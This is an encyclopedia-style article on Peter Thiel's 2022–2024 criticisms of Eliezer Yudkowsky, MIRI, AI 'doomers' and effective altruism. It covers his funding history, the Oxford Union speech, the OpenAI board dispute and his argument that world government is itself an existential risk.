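# Peter Thiel's statements on Yudkowsky, AI doomers and effective altruism, 2023–2024

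## Thiel, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute before 2023

Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, spent about ten years funding the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 he publicly criticized the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the wider movement that had formed around the same fear. Thiel's criticism relies on this early history, because he describes Yudkowsky as hopeful in the years he funded the institute and despairing later.

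Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is a self-taught writer and theorist of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The problem of making a powerful AI pursue what its makers or humanity want is now called alignment; Yudkowsky's early term was "friendly AI". In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking, whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Many live around Berkeley, which is why Thiel calls them the "East Bay rationalists". They overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The movement believes one of those ways is to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "AI doomers" is an informal and often hostile name for people who think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower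 humanity.

Thiel is a libertarian whose best-known idea is the stagnation thesis, which holds that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. Someone who believes that has an obvious reason to dislike a campaign to slow down AI.

### From building AI to making it safe, 2000–2005

Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the Singularity, the moment when technology produces minds smarter than human ones and ordinary forecasting no longer works. He assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be moral, so the sooner it arrived the better. He wrote the paper "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, and in 1999 he launched a mailing list "to assist in the common goal of reaching the Singularity". A second paper, "The Plan to Singularity", followed on 1 January 2000. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine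 Atkins.

Yudkowsky dropped the assumption early. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, dates the change to between 2000 and 2003. The institute's tax form for 2000 already gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The best evidence is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long technical document published in June of that year. Yudkowsky wrote that beyond the goal of creating a mind equal to or greater than a human's, there is the question of whether that mind will benefit the world, and he set out to describe the design features that would make it benevolent.

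Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superhuman AI, provided it was safe. In July 2001 the institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help create one. It cancelled Flare in 2003 but continued the larger effort, and that same year Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers".

By 2005 Yudkowsky was presenting AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity. That year the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and he wrote his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. One of them, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is usually dated 2008, when the book appeared, but according to Timelines he wrote it in 2005, before Thiel's support began.

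Thiel's first recorded donation was to a fundraiser that opened on 20 December 2005. *Creating Friendly AI* had appeared four and a half years earlier, and even the latest date for Yudkowsky's turn to safety is about two years before the fundraiser. Thiel therefore never funded Yudkowsky's carefree phase, if that is what Thiel meant by the "hopeful" Yudkowsky in his Oxford Union speech in January 2023.

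A donor could still easily have seen the institute as a builder of AI. In April 2006, in the comments on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), a reader named Kip Werking asked the institute why its people worked so hard to hasten the Singularity if they dreaded it. The reply was that the institute wanted to raise the probability of friendly AI and of an "acceptable intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway improvement in machine intelligence that people could live with. Outsiders' descriptions of the institute differed for years. Thiel's biography at Cato Unbound, a libertarian journal, says the institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", while *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, described its mission as lowering the risks.

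### What Thiel gave, and why

In that first fundraiser Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and the institute reached the full amount. He joined its board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before the campaign closed. In May came the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford whose founders, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, were the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. (The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013.)

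In 2007, Boing Boing reported a $400,000 matching challenge, "backed by" Thiel, for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". Thiel did not give the whole $400,000 himself, as the institute's appeal, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who examined the institute's tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), found that Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. He also found that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of the institute's revenue.

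At the end of 2010 Thiel held an evening for wealthy Silicon Valley guests and promised to match each guest's gifts to eight unusual organisations, including the institute, up to $1,000 per organisation. About 200 people attended, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*. His direct support was worth more. Notes of a February 2011 conversation with the institute's staff, available from Open Philanthropy (2011), put its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, equal to about half the institute's expenses of around $500,000.

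Thiel's total donations are reported as "at least $1.6 million", often without a source. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated in April 2026, supports this figure, crediting the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. That makes the foundation the fifth-largest named donor, a few thousand dollars behind Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype. "At least" is the right wording because the entry is for the foundation and may not include Thiel's personal gifts from the early years. The three sums above ($100,000, $125,000 and $250,000) total $475,000, so most of the money must have come in other years. According to Timelines, the funding continued until 2015.

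In September 2007, between sessions of the second Singularity Summit, Thiel told Ronald Bailey why he funded the Singularity Institute, in an interview for Reason titled *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he gave to causes that would benefit everyone but were too long-term for companies, at 20 to 40 years, and too unconventional for governments and universities. He also wanted to make sure that "the technology arc is positive rather than negative". Thiel knew that the institute's chief goal was to make future AIs friendly to humans. Bailey stated this in his introduction, and in a 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the institute quoted Thiel in favour of research on "a world in which AI will be friendly to humans".

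The same interview contains much of his later complaint. Bailey asked about Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had proposed that humanity give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel called the idea "not even wrong". He argued that if the virtuous gave these technologies up, the wicked would develop them, and that only "a totalitarian world-state" could enforce a ban everywhere. He preferred to "hit the accelerator really hard" and have free countries get there first. In 2007 Thiel could be both an accelerationist and a donor to AI safety, because the institute then proposed to build a safe AI itself and was not asking anyone to stop. He did not put forward the stagnation thesis in the interview. He talked of technologies "accelerating very quickly", though he did complain that government interference was slowing down medicine.

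*Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford*, a post on LessWrong, described Thiel as perhaps the Singularity Institute's primary donor and also as an investor in Vicarious, a company trying to build AGI. In 2013 he spoke at the Effective Altruism Summit, an early gathering of the movement, which he later called dangerous.

Around then, the institute went from relying largely on a few technology donors to depending heavily on effective altruist money. GiveWell had declined to recommend it in 2012. In August 2016, a year after Thiel's funding ended, Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in effective altruism, gave it a first grant of $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research. Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's list is now $15.9 million, nearly ten times Thiel's.

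### The loss of hope, 2013–2022

In 2013 the institute cut back its public outreach to concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. Its official purpose still included implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary". In October 2017, Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argued that nobody should wait for a clear signal that AGI is close. In late 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default, and in December 2020 it admitted that the work it had begun in 2017 was going slowly and that it needed to change its approach.

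Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, made his despair famous. He opened by writing that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should work on dying "with slightly more dignity". Doubling the chance of survival, he wrote, would take it "from 0% to 0%". He wrote that MIRI had failed at the problem and at least knew it, and he gave other researchers' approaches no better odds. He argued that persuading the leading companies would not be enough either, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

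That is a joke about rounding, and the post's definition of dignity depends on it. Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. For a probability of survival *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. A project that raises *p* from 0.01% to 0.02% changes almost nothing in ordinary terms, but it earns a full bit, compared with 0.58 of a bit for going from 50% to 60%. The measure gives people a reason to keep working when success is very unlikely. Yudkowsky concedes that enough bits would add up to survival, but then tells readers not to get their hopes up.

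Most of the post consists of questions and answers about conduct. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that dignity means accepting death and giving up the fight ("Don't be ridiculous"), since that would not improve the odds. He thinks research that might produce a warning is still worth doing, even if managers ignore the warning. He says people should not bet everything on a clever scheme just because they are doomed if it fails. They can instead see the situation as it is, so that they are ready to use any unexpected luck. They should not lie to keep others calm, run through the streets wailing, or break their ethics for a plan that would not work anyway. Yudkowsky says he is "trying a little less hard" himself after burning out, and recalls fighting hardest when survival looked more like a 50% chance.

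That recollection is the best support for Thiel's contrast. Yudkowsky's estimate fell from roughly even odds to almost nothing. But he had written about the danger all along, and later lost confidence that anyone would deal with it in time.

The post's date, April 1st, makes it difficult to quote. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", then corrects himself and calls it "a preview of what might be needful to say later" if matters get that desperate. When the confused questioner asks how to decide which world to live in, he answers that one does so by figuring out what is true. Just before this exchange, he had written that one should leave people who might panic "an easy line of retreat", and the April Fool's answer provides that retreat. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, endorsed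 a clarification that only this answer and the title were jokes and the rest was serious. The title was a joke partly because a high estimate of doom is not a strategy, so it is a mistake to cite "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's policy.

Many LessWrong readers disliked it, and one replied that emotionally it was "tantamount to giving up". Yudkowsky followed it on 5 June 2022 with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, which made it harder to dismiss the earlier post as an April Fools' joke. MIRI (2024) pointed newcomers to that essay in its January 2024 strategy update, which ranked policy and communications above research.

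## The Oxford Union speech and its contrast between the old and new Yudkowsky

The earliest known version of Thiel's complaint comes from a talk at Stanford on 4 November 2022, 26 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The talk predated the public campaigns of 2023, and few people outside the field were arguing at the time about whether AI might kill everyone. The schedule of Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022) lists the talk as "The End of the Future". Thiel blamed stagnation on fear, arguing that people had come to see science as too dangerous to push forward. Tyler Cowen, an economist who also spoke there, described the talk in Marginal Revolution's *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference* (2022) as Thiel's "concessions to Greta", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

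The part about AI survives in an automatic transcript with some errors, such as "Mary" for MIRI. Thiel said he had been involved "peripherally" with some East Bay rationalist groups, though he was an adviser to the Singularity Institute and one of its biggest donors. He recalled that in the 2000s the institute regarded AGI as the most important technology in history and meant to make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that its people "didn't seem to be working that hard on the AGI anymore" and had become more pessimistic. He said it had turned into a "Burning Man camp", a reference to the festival in the Nevada desert, and had gone from "transhumanist to Luddite" in 15 years. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, but Thiel applies the name to anyone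 who wants to slow or stop a technology.

Thiel then read out the summary at the top of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death With Dignity". He compared its message to handing out Kool-Aid at the People's Temple, the sect whose members died in a mass murder-suicide at Jonestown in 1978.

Between the reading and the Kool-Aid remark, Thiel came close to making Yudkowsky's own argument. He said that one could probably find the danger "deeply in the logic of the whole AI program", that with a superhuman AGI "you will never know that it's aligned", and that people had avoided this "very deep problem" for about 20 years. It is unclear whether he was giving his own view or describing someone else's. If it was his own, the difficulty of the problem is enough to explain the pessimism, without supposing that the group went strange. The charge of avoidance also fits the Singularity Institute poorly, because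 Yudkowsky had been publishing on this problem since 2001.

### The passage at Oxford, step by step

Ten weeks later, on 16 January 2023, Thiel gave a reworked version of the talk at the Oxford Union, a student debating society that was opening its 200th year. *Peter Thiel bashes "Greta and the autistic children's crusade" at Oxford Union* (2023), a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, covers his attacks on universities, environmentalists and the National Health Service but leaves out AI, which he reached only about 20 minutes into a 27-minute speech.

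AI still mattered to Thiel's argument because computing was the exception in his stagnation thesis. If even the people most enthusiastic about AI had become afraid of it, then the fear had reached the last field that was making progress.

The quotations from this passage come from a rough transcription in New Savanna's blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). The transcription has "might of a fight" where Thiel was repeating "much of a fight", so the quotations are close to what he said but may get small words wrong.

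Thiel began by describing the mood "circa 2003", when people thought that a computer smarter than any human being would be "kind of dangerous" and that they would have to work very hard to make it friendly. Even so, he said, their story about AI was "a generally positive utopian one", and they did not yet extend to AI any misgivings they had about biotechnology, rockets or nuclear power.

Some people saw the danger of AI before 2003. Bill Joy proposed giving up AI in 2000, an idea Thiel later dismissed in his interview with Reason, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001. But Thiel's own account of 2003 includes the danger and the need to make AI friendly, so he cannot be accusing Yudkowsky of noticing the danger late. He remembers Yudkowsky's institute as confident that hard work would deal with the danger, which is fair, because the institute was still looking for brilliant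 programmers to build the AI.

Thiel then said that the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", while accepting the need to be "a little bit careful". This is the weakest step in his argument, because the description fits Yudkowsky only before he turned to safety, which he did years before Thiel's first recorded gift. In the 2007 interview, Thiel was the accelerationist. His Stanford version, in which the institute wanted both to build AGI and to make it friendly, is more accurate.

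In 2015, Thiel reconnected with people from the institute and felt that they were no longer "pushing the AI thing as fast as before". He was right, as the institute had turned to the mathematics of friendly AI in 2013 and was not racing to build anything. Nobody else can check his impression of an "escapist Burning Man camp".

His Stanford remark that they had also become more pessimistic by then is only partly right, because the pessimism predated his reunion and 2015 was one of the more hopeful years. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Nate Soares, soon to be the institute's executive director, gave only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 impressed him so much that he raised his estimate to 10% or more, though it later fell again.

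Thiel concluded from his impressions that the group had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite", and that it now wanted to slow AI down and thought AI was "kind of a bad thing on net". He said that "Death With Dignity" had "finally confirmed" his suspicion, and he read the summary aloud again. He added that people who would not even try very hard did not deserve to die with much dignity.

Thiel named Yudkowsky only at this point, introducing him as one of the "thought leaders" of futurist AI without describing his earlier beliefs. The contrast between an old and a new Yudkowsky is therefore an inference from Thiel's contrast between the institute's early years and one post by its co-founder. The inference is reasonable, since Yudkowsky was the institute's main thinker throughout. Thiel used the words "utopian" and "Luddite", but "defeatist" does not appear in either transcription of his remarks.

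### The April Fool's date and the name on the post

Thiel dated the post to "April of this year" at Stanford and to "April 2022" at Oxford. He did not mention in either passage that Yudkowsky had published it on 1 April. In *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, a hostile reviewer, agoat4zazzie, thought the date might make both speeches "pretty embarrassing".

The omission matters less than that, because the summary Thiel read was serious and Yudkowsky had already used the same phrase in earnest. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and recommended "trying to die with more dignity". The reviewer also wrote, without giving a source, that Yudkowsky had since admitted to overreacting a little. Everything Yudkowsky published on the subject over the following year suggests otherwise.

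Thiel was less justified in presenting the post as an announcement by MIRI. The "strategy" in the title was a joke, and MIRI's researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had a "0%" chance of survival. In a survey about a year before the post, five of them put the chance that AI would end in disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small, but three of the five gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster.

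### Opposing technology and giving up

Thiel used this one post to charge that Yudkowsky's circle had turned against technology and that it had given up. Either charge could be true without the other. For example, someone who campaigns to ban a technology has turned against it but has not given up.

"Death With Dignity" is poor evidence that Yudkowsky opposed technology, because he does not ask in it for a halt to AI. It is much better evidence that he had lost hope, since he calls survival "unattainable" in the second sentence. It is less clear that he had also given up trying, because he told readers to keep improving humanity's odds.

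Others besides Thiel disliked the tone. A reply on LessWrong, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but called Yudkowsky's way of putting it "demotivating and depressing". In card games, playing to your outs means playing as if you will draw the few cards that could still save you. This advice is almost the same as Yudkowsky's, but it sounds like advice for a player who still wants to win.

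Thiel's book *Zero to One* (2014) may explain why the tone bothered him so much. In it he praised "definite optimism", the belief that the future will be better if people make plans and carry them out. In 2003 the institute had a definite plan to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. By 2022 Yudkowsky expected the worst and had no plan that he believed in. Thiel described this change correctly, though he gave it the wrong name.

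"Luddite" became a better description of Yudkowsky ten weeks after the Oxford speech. On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to stop large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, everywhere and indefinitely, and he wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if enforcement required it.

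That article makes Yudkowsky a Luddite by Thiel's broad definition, but the comparison with the textile workers is looser. They attacked machines that threatened their livelihoods, while Yudkowsky objected to a single technology because he expected it to kill everyone. He said he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, provided this did not complicate the ban. That exception suggests he had not turned against transhumanism.

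The article also weakens the charge that Yudkowsky had given up. He wrote that he and his partner would regard such a change of policy as a miracle, but he still asked for it in one of the best-known magazines in the world. A year later, MIRI (2024) reported in its newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI were losing faith in research, but the possibility of stopping AI gave them a reason to carry on. Yudkowsky had believed since the early 2000s that a superhuman AI would be dangerous unless someone deliberately made it safe.

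### Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis"

Thiel told his Stanford audience that they might dismiss Yudkowsky's post as a product of a "post-COVID mental breakdown world". To show that the problem was older and wider, he cited a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Thiel compared academics like Bostrom to the Mouth of Sauron, the Dark Lord's spokesman in *The Lord of the Rings*. He said such academics had nothing of their own to say and were useful only as a guide to the spirit of the age.

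Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines a vulnerable world as roughly one in which civilization almost certainly gets devastated by default at some level of technological development. For example, amateur biologists might become able to kill millions, or a new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. "By default" refers to three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible acts. No institution can reliably solve global problems when powerful countries would rather not cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody.

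Thiel presented the paper as "a four-part program" and read out the parts:

1. restrict technological development;
2. ensure that there is no large population with a "recognizably human distribution of motives";
3. establish extremely effective preventive policing;
4. establish effective global governance.

These lines are in the paper almost word for word, but Thiel told his audience that "you only need to do these four things", as if Bostrom wanted them all. Bostrom lists them as theoretical possibilities, one for stopping technology and one for removing each of the three features, and later finds little promise in the first two. Thiel joked that the second, which Bostrom was not recommending, sounded incompatible with diversity policies.

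Bostrom concludes that general protection against dangerous inventions would require closing the gaps in both policing and global governance. The policing would have to block small groups "with extremely high reliability", which is hard to imagine without surveillance of nearly everyone. Bostrom describes what safety would require and does not claim that it would be worthwhile. Still, the world government Thiel objects to has a basis in Bostrom's argument.

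Thiel also did not show that Bostrom is wrong about the danger. In effect, he accepts the choice between dangerous technology and a global state, and prefers the technology. To avoid the choice, he would have to show that the inventions are less dangerous than Bostrom thinks, or find another way to protect against them.

Thiel cited Bostrom's paper again at Oxford, but New Savanna's transcription stops before he gets to it. One listener complained on LessWrong that he had "grossly misquoted" the paper. If Thiel read the same four lines he had read at Stanford, the fault was in how he presented them.

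### Replies to the speech

That complaint was part of the top comment on *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union*, a LessWrong thread. The commenter also observed that Thiel had not offered or cited any "object-level" argument against AI risk, meaning one about the technology itself. Both points hold for the transcribed part of the speech. Thiel described how a group of people had changed, and even if he was right about every detail, AI could still be as dangerous as they feared. The commenter upvoted the post anyway, because it was useful to know how outsiders saw the community.

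Another reader in the thread sided with Thiel and supplied some of the missing argument. This reader called the community's alarm "uncalled for" and said its arguments all amounted to "what if?". In the reader's view, engineers should keep building and deal with side effects as they appear, as they always have. The reader added that nobody knew what future AI would look like, and that people would be better equipped to handle it once they did.

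The answer was that being "better" equipped might not be enough. The discussion then reached a crux, which is how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expects a fast jump, so that people must solve alignment before a superintelligence arrives or not at all. The economist Robin Hanson expects a slower change, which would leave time to fix problems along the way, as in ordinary engineering. Thiel took no position on this question in the transcribed passages.

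Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, replied in Vox with *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (Belfield, 2023). He took Thiel to be blaming existential risk research for stagnation, and answered that the technologists he had urged to think about their responsibilities were not usually too fearful. He also denied that slowing down was the field's only idea. It favours "differential technology development", which means speeding up safe or defensive technologies relative to dangerous ones. His examples were faster vaccine production, low-carbon steel and Anthropic's research on alignment. He did not think speeding up such technologies would be enough, and also wanted safety tests for high-risk AI and international agreements.

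This is a good reply on behalf of existential risk research in general, but it does little to defend Yudkowsky, whom Belfield never mentions and who was soon demanding a complete stop to large training runs. Belfield also underestimated Thiel's past involvement, describing it as "a passing interest" and "some money". He was more accurate in noting that Thiel had made his own preparations for a collapse. Thiel had bought 193 acres in New Zealand for a reported $13.5 million, and in 2022 the authorities refused him permission to build a lodge there.

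The warmest response came from the economist Jerry Bowyer in the Christian magazine WORLD. *A remarkable word of warning* praised the speech as a defence of classical liberalism in the form of a medieval disputation, with a rebuttal to each thesis. Bowyer wrongly attributed the "death-with-dignity approach" to Singularity University, a separate organisation. He paid more attention than the other critics to the ending, where Thiel set the fear of technological apocalypse against the New Testament's warning about the Antichrist, who comes to power by promising "peace and safety". Bowyer thought Thiel wanted his audience to fear the Antichrist more and the apocalypse less.

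## Effective altruism as a danger greater than AI, November 2023 to December 2024

### The dinner with Sam Altman

In November 2023 Thiel had dinner in Los Angeles with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and warned him about the effective altruists in his company. Thiel said Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Altman dismissed the warning, pointing out that Elon Musk, a co-founder who had long raised alarms about AI, had left OpenAI in 2018. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* takes the quotation from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article based on *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. Thiel's remark was private and a reporter published it 16 months later, so it deserves less weight than his recorded statements.

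On 17 November, soon after the dinner, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Thiel seemed to have been right. Fortune (2023) quoted Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who blamed the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Helen Toner, a board member with ties to the movement, said the decision was about the board's own role.

Most of the later evidence supports Toner. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who removed Altman, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025) shows that it began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's complaint that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came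 to trial, Toner testified that the board had removed Altman over his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Newsday, 2026).

The law firm WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and reached a similar conclusion. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, since Altman was back in charge. But Toner and Sutskever had no reason to protect him, and they also said the problem was his honesty. Sutskever took most of his evidence from screenshots that another executive, Mira Murati, had given him, and he did not check it with others. This gives reason to doubt some of the charges against Altman, but it does not show that the directors had a different motive.

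AI safety was still part of the dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12* (2025), listed the incidents in Hagey's article, several of which involved safety reviews. In one, Altman said that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board doubted its control over the company at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. The Decoder concluded from Hagey's reporting that safety concerns were central to the firing, while Mowshowitz concluded from the same reporting that it had nothing to do with effective altruism. Both conclusions are slightly overstated, because the directors thought Altman had misled them, partly about safety.

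A remark by Toner, one of the directors, fits Thiel's warning better. After the board fired Altman, OpenAI's executives told it that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. Thiel had predicted that the "safety people" would destroy OpenAI, and Toner could at least imagine accepting that outcome. The board eventually gave way and Altman returned.

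The claim about "half the people" looks exaggerated. Sutskever had expected employees to welcome the change, but so many threatened to leave that the board had to reverse itself. Some of them may have shared Yudkowsky's fears and still preferred Altman, but they did not behave like a workforce under Yudkowsky's influence.

### Calvinists and the Chinese Communist Party

Three months later, on 21 February 2024, Thiel discussed the same people in an interview with Tyler Cowen in front of an audience in Miami. Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* provides a full transcript.

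Cowen suggested that Thiel was really a Calvinist. Thiel replied that he doubted he agreed with even one of Calvinism's five points. He objected most to total depravity, the doctrine that sin has corrupted every part of human nature, because he took it to mean that people cannot trust their own reasoning. He said an "effective altruist, East Bay rationalist" was much closer to Calvinism than he was. Such people look rational from the outside, he said, but among themselves they think that the mind is "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for tangled code, and that one can never be right about anything, only "a little bit less wrong", a pun on LessWrong.

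Thiel later told Cowen that Calvinism and the belief that the world will somehow muddle through share the fault of distrusting human agency, human thought and "our ability to make choices".

The joke has some basis, because much of the writing on LessWrong is about the mistakes human minds make. But people study their mistakes because they hope to reason better, and Yudkowsky in particular has plenty of faith in reasoning. He argued his way to near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, and he has held to that conclusion although many experts disagree.

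Thiel also raised the question of choice when he told a questioner that he was not "a p(doom), EA East Bay rationalist" and that the future was "up to us". P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Such an estimate can encourage fatalism, and "Death With Dignity" had that effect on some readers. But it does not have to, because the estimate can change with what people do. Yudkowsky's own measure of dignity assumes this.

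Thiel also criticised the same circle for the opposite fault. When an audience member asked why both Bostrom and the communists ended up wanting a world government, Thiel said they were probably "pretty optimistic about human nature". The two criticisms are compatible if he meant that these people trust rulers too much and individuals too little, but he did not explain this.

Near the end, Thiel said there was "an intuition" that effective altruists were not just fifth columnists, meaning secret agents of an enemy, but "simply are doing what the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wants", which was to stop large language models. The sentence is confused, but he seems to have meant that effective altruists serve the party's interests whether or not they intend to.

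Thiel offered no evidence about what the party wanted, and he gave arguments for either country having the advantage in AI. China, he said, would not hesitate to train AI on all its people and so would put it to use sooner. But he also said that America was probably ahead and that censorship might cripple Chinese models. Only the second argument gives the party a reason to want AI stopped. Thiel then worried that an American lead might be dangerous, since China might decide to invade Taiwan within a year or two instead of waiting a decade.

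If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China would gain. That is a sensible objection to a pause in one country, but Yudkowsky had asked for a halt everywhere, which would bind China too.

### The argument in four steps

In Miami, Thiel spoke of "apocalyptic fears around AI that I think deserve to be taken seriously". But when someone asked whether AI would destroy humanity, he said he was "much more worried about the humans trying to stop the AI". He argued that any force strong enough to stop AI would probably also be strong enough to destroy the world.

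He gave the reasoning for this in several separate answers, and he repeated much of it that October in an interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. The risks are real. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each bring catastrophe.
2. The proposed cure is global control, because someone has to stop every person and every country from building the dangerous thing.
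3. Nobody could reverse such control once it existed.
4. A totalitarian world government therefore belongs on the list of existential risks, and Thiel finds it "at least as scary as the others".

Thiel relied on Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" for the second step. In Miami he described it as an essay on stopping "all the AI risks", although it concerns dangerous inventions in general. At Hoover he said that stopping AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere".

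The third step is partly an inference, since Thiel did not say outright that a world state would last forever. He said it would be a power with no check and that "there would be no outside left". He compared it to East Germany with no escape. East Germans could see that life was better in the West, and many fled there, but the subjects of a world state would have nowhere to flee and no rival country to learn from. This is a good reason to expect a world tyranny to last longer than earlier ones, but it does not prove that the tyranny would be permanent, because empires also break up from within.

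Effective altruists can accept the fourth step without changing their views, because their definition of existential risk covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that contains Yudkowsky's two chapters, also has a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a world government would make totalitarianism more likely to last. People in the field had already identified this risk, although Thiel spoke as if they had missed it. Their real disagreement with him is about how likely each disaster is.

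Cowen countered that a collapse into disorder was the greater risk, and found it hard to imagine any single power ruling even the Middle East. Thiel answered that he would have agreed just after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when he expected terrorism and chaos everywhere. Instead, he said, there was little terrorism, and governments gained the Patriot Act (an American law that widened surveillance) and "incredible tracking of money flows". He added that it was now hard even to have a secret Swiss bank account.

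The example shows that frightened people accept surveillance, which can outlast the emergency. It also shows governments tracking money across the world without merging into one state. Cowen asked Thiel what he would measure to see where things were heading, and Thiel said he did not think the question was "really empirical". That makes it hard to know what evidence would change his mind.

### The Antichrist "as an effective altruist"

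Thiel also makes the same argument in religious terms, with the world state as the Antichrist and the catastrophe as Armageddon, the last battle in the Book of Revelation. He uses "Antichrist" loosely, for a person, an ideology or a system that aims at world power.

Thiel starts from two works of fiction published before the First World War, a tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the novel *Lord of the World* by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist takes over the world, and Thiel complains that neither author explains how. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, and everyone submits. Thiel thinks a writer after 1945 could easily fill this plot hole. Nuclear weapons had made the end of the world believable, and *One World or None*, a 1946 short film, presented world government as the only alternative. Thiel's modern Antichrist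 would therefore come to power by "constantly talking about Armageddon" and offering to prevent it.

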